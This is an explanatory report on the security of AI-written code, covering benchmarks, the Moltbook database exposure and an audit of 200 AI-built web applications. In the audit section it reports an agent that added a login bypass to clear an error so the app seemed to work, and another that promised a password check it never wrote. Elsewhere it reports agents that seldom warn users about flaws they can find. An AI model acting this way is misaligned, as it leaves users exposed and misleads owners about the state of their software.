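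BaxBench tests still exposed flaws in late 2026. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports one run, without any security reminder, that tried each of the 28 scenarios in a single framework. Of the 26 programs that worked, nine had a flaw that BaxBench's attacks could exploit.

### Tasks built from real flaws

SusVibes is a benchmark of tasks in existing code, based on 186 features from open-source Python projects. A human programmer had first written each feature insecurely, and the project later fixed the flaw. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed each feature and asked agents to write it again, without mentioning security. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best agent wrote working code for 57% of the features, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of them.

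Endor Labs runs a leaderboard that extends SusVibes to newer agents. In March 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for function and 17.3% for security, and Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7% and 13.4%. Endor Labs, which sells security products, concludes that agents are getting much better at writing code that works but not at writing safe code. It changed the benchmark to stop agents from finding the fixes in the projects' version history, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the original SusVibes scores.

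*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is larger and covers more languages and more recent models. It has three tasks for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent fills in the affected function, writes the whole file, or rebuilds a section of up to several thousand lines from a specification. The six models wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that was both working and secure, on 25.1% of the tasks.

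In one of the whole-file tasks, Kimi K3 had to write the code that imports uploaded archives of YAML files. The standard YAML reader has a safe mode that treats a file purely as data, but Kimi K3 used the unsafe default mode. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe mode and passed all the tests.

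The models did best on flaws that careful programming prevents, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They avoided these in 34% of attempts. They almost never avoided flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply should leave out (0.7%). Some of those tasks may be unfair, because an agent can't always guess which data the owner considers private. Wu and colleagues also favoured flaws that needed large fixes in large projects, so the 25.1% figure doesn't estimate how often everyday applications are safe.

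They then repeated the tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
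| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the reminder greatly improved security and hardly affected function. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't do so unless asked. The reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy. In SusVibes, hints about security had lowered the agents' functional scores by about seven points, so the newer models may be better at writing code that is both secure and functional, although the tasks are different.

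Agents' code was no less secure when they rebuilt a large section than when they filled in a single function, and GPT-5.6 Sol did noticeably better on the larger tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the agent to write the same flaw again. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were secure 91% of the time when that code was secure and 42% of the time when it wasn't. All five models tested did worse when the similar code was insecure.

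A coding agent starting a new project has no old flaws to copy, but it may copy flaws from its own earlier code. If it leaves a permission check out of the first page it writes, it may use that page as a model for the next ten. OpenAI's engineers saw Codex spread other bad coding patterns this way.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, attracted wide attention at the end of January 2026. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and that AI had built it from his idea of the architecture. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its entire database without logging in.

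According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included the access keys of 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An outsider could have used the keys to post as any agent on the site. Some of the conversations contained users' keys for other companies' services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

Moltbook used Supabase, the database service that Vibe Code Bench also gives its agents. Supabase lets a visitor's browser contact the database directly, and the owner is supposed to set rules for which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, but the site worked normally because legitimate requests still returned the right results.

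Moltbook's team responded quickly, but needed several attempts.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the open database |
| 23:29 | Moltbook protects the tables with agents' keys and owners' details |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook protects private messages and several other tables |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks those changes |
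| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The repair came just under three hours after the report. The timeline doesn't show how long the data had been exposed before that, or whether anyone else had copied it.

Fortune (2026) also reported the exposure, but its figures came from Wiz, which sells security tools. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, which is better confirmation.

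A review of the access rules before launch would have caught the problem. Without logging in, the reviewer sends one read request and one write request to every table in the database and confirms that it refuses anything the public shouldn't be able to do. An agent could write and run these checks in a few minutes. The checks have to cover every table, since Moltbook's first repairs protected some and left others open.

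It is unclear whether an AI agent or the founder was responsible for the missing rules, but nobody checked for them before the site opened to the public.

### 200 applications already online

Moltbook's mistake was common. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications, chosen at random from open-source projects in which Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable had written at least 90% of the code. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Faulty access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications.

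Two of the researchers confirmed every flaw by hand and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical in severity. The sample excludes private code, so commercial products with a security team may be more secure.

Deng and colleagues also studied how each flaw got into the code. In one application, the agent left a note to add a password check later but never added it, so the login page accepted any password. In another, it added a permission check for new requests but left 11 older ones unprotected.

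About 8% of the flaws came from attempts to fix other problems. When a login error stopped one application from working, the agent added a way to bypass the login. The error disappeared, so a user who only checks whether the application works would be satisfied.

### Do people make the same mistakes?

People make these mistakes too. Every task in SusVibes comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, and Zhao and colleagues chose the features for that reason. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents are safer than people, even though the original versions would score 0% for security under the benchmark's rule and the best agent scored 11.8%. A fair comparison would also include features that people wrote securely the first time.

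OWASP, an organisation that tracks common security flaws, found faulty access control in 3.74% of web applications in general, and the audit of AI-built applications found it in 64%. Deng and colleagues, who cite the OWASP figure, warn against comparing the two directly because the applications and the methods of finding flaws are very different. Four AI audits and a human check of each application will find more flaws than a quick scan would.

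Deng and colleagues found that flaws are very common in AI-built applications, but they didn't audit any applications written by people, so their study can't show that AI made flaws more common. Researchers could settle the question by running the same audit on human-written applications matched for size, age and purpose.

Even if agents and people make mistakes at the same rate, AI can increase the number of unsafe applications. The typical project that Deng and colleagues collected had more than 8,000 lines of code and took about eight days from the first saved change to the last. That leaves little time for review, and many people who publish such applications don't know what to look for.

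### Can models find the flaws they write?

The audit of those 200 applications is also good evidence that models of early 2026 could find many real flaws in code that similar models had written, when someone set them up to look. AI agents did most of the searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates, which came down to 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tested whether each one was real and kept 1,287. Human reviewers confirmed 92% of those.

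Coding agents can often find security flaws in their own code when asked, but they rarely warn the user unprompted. Sun and colleagues tested three newer models on C and C++ code in which the agent had just written a known flaw. When asked to review their work for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. Without that request, Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern in its final message in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A scaffold that asked for a review after every change could catch many of these flaws with little extra effort.

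Finding a flaw is easier than repairing it. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on 353 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and counted a run as a success only if the result passed every check. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, at 28%. Agents often completed only part of a task, so an application's owner still needs to test an agent's repairs.

A second model may also find flaws that the first one missed. On 44% of the tasks in the tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working and secure code, while the best single model did so on 25.1%. But those tests had models write code, and results could differ when a model reviews another model's code.

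A reviewer of either kind also needs to know what the application should refuse. The dentist could add a sentence to the original request saying that patients may see only their own appointments. An agent could then write a test that signs in as one patient and requests another patient's appointments.
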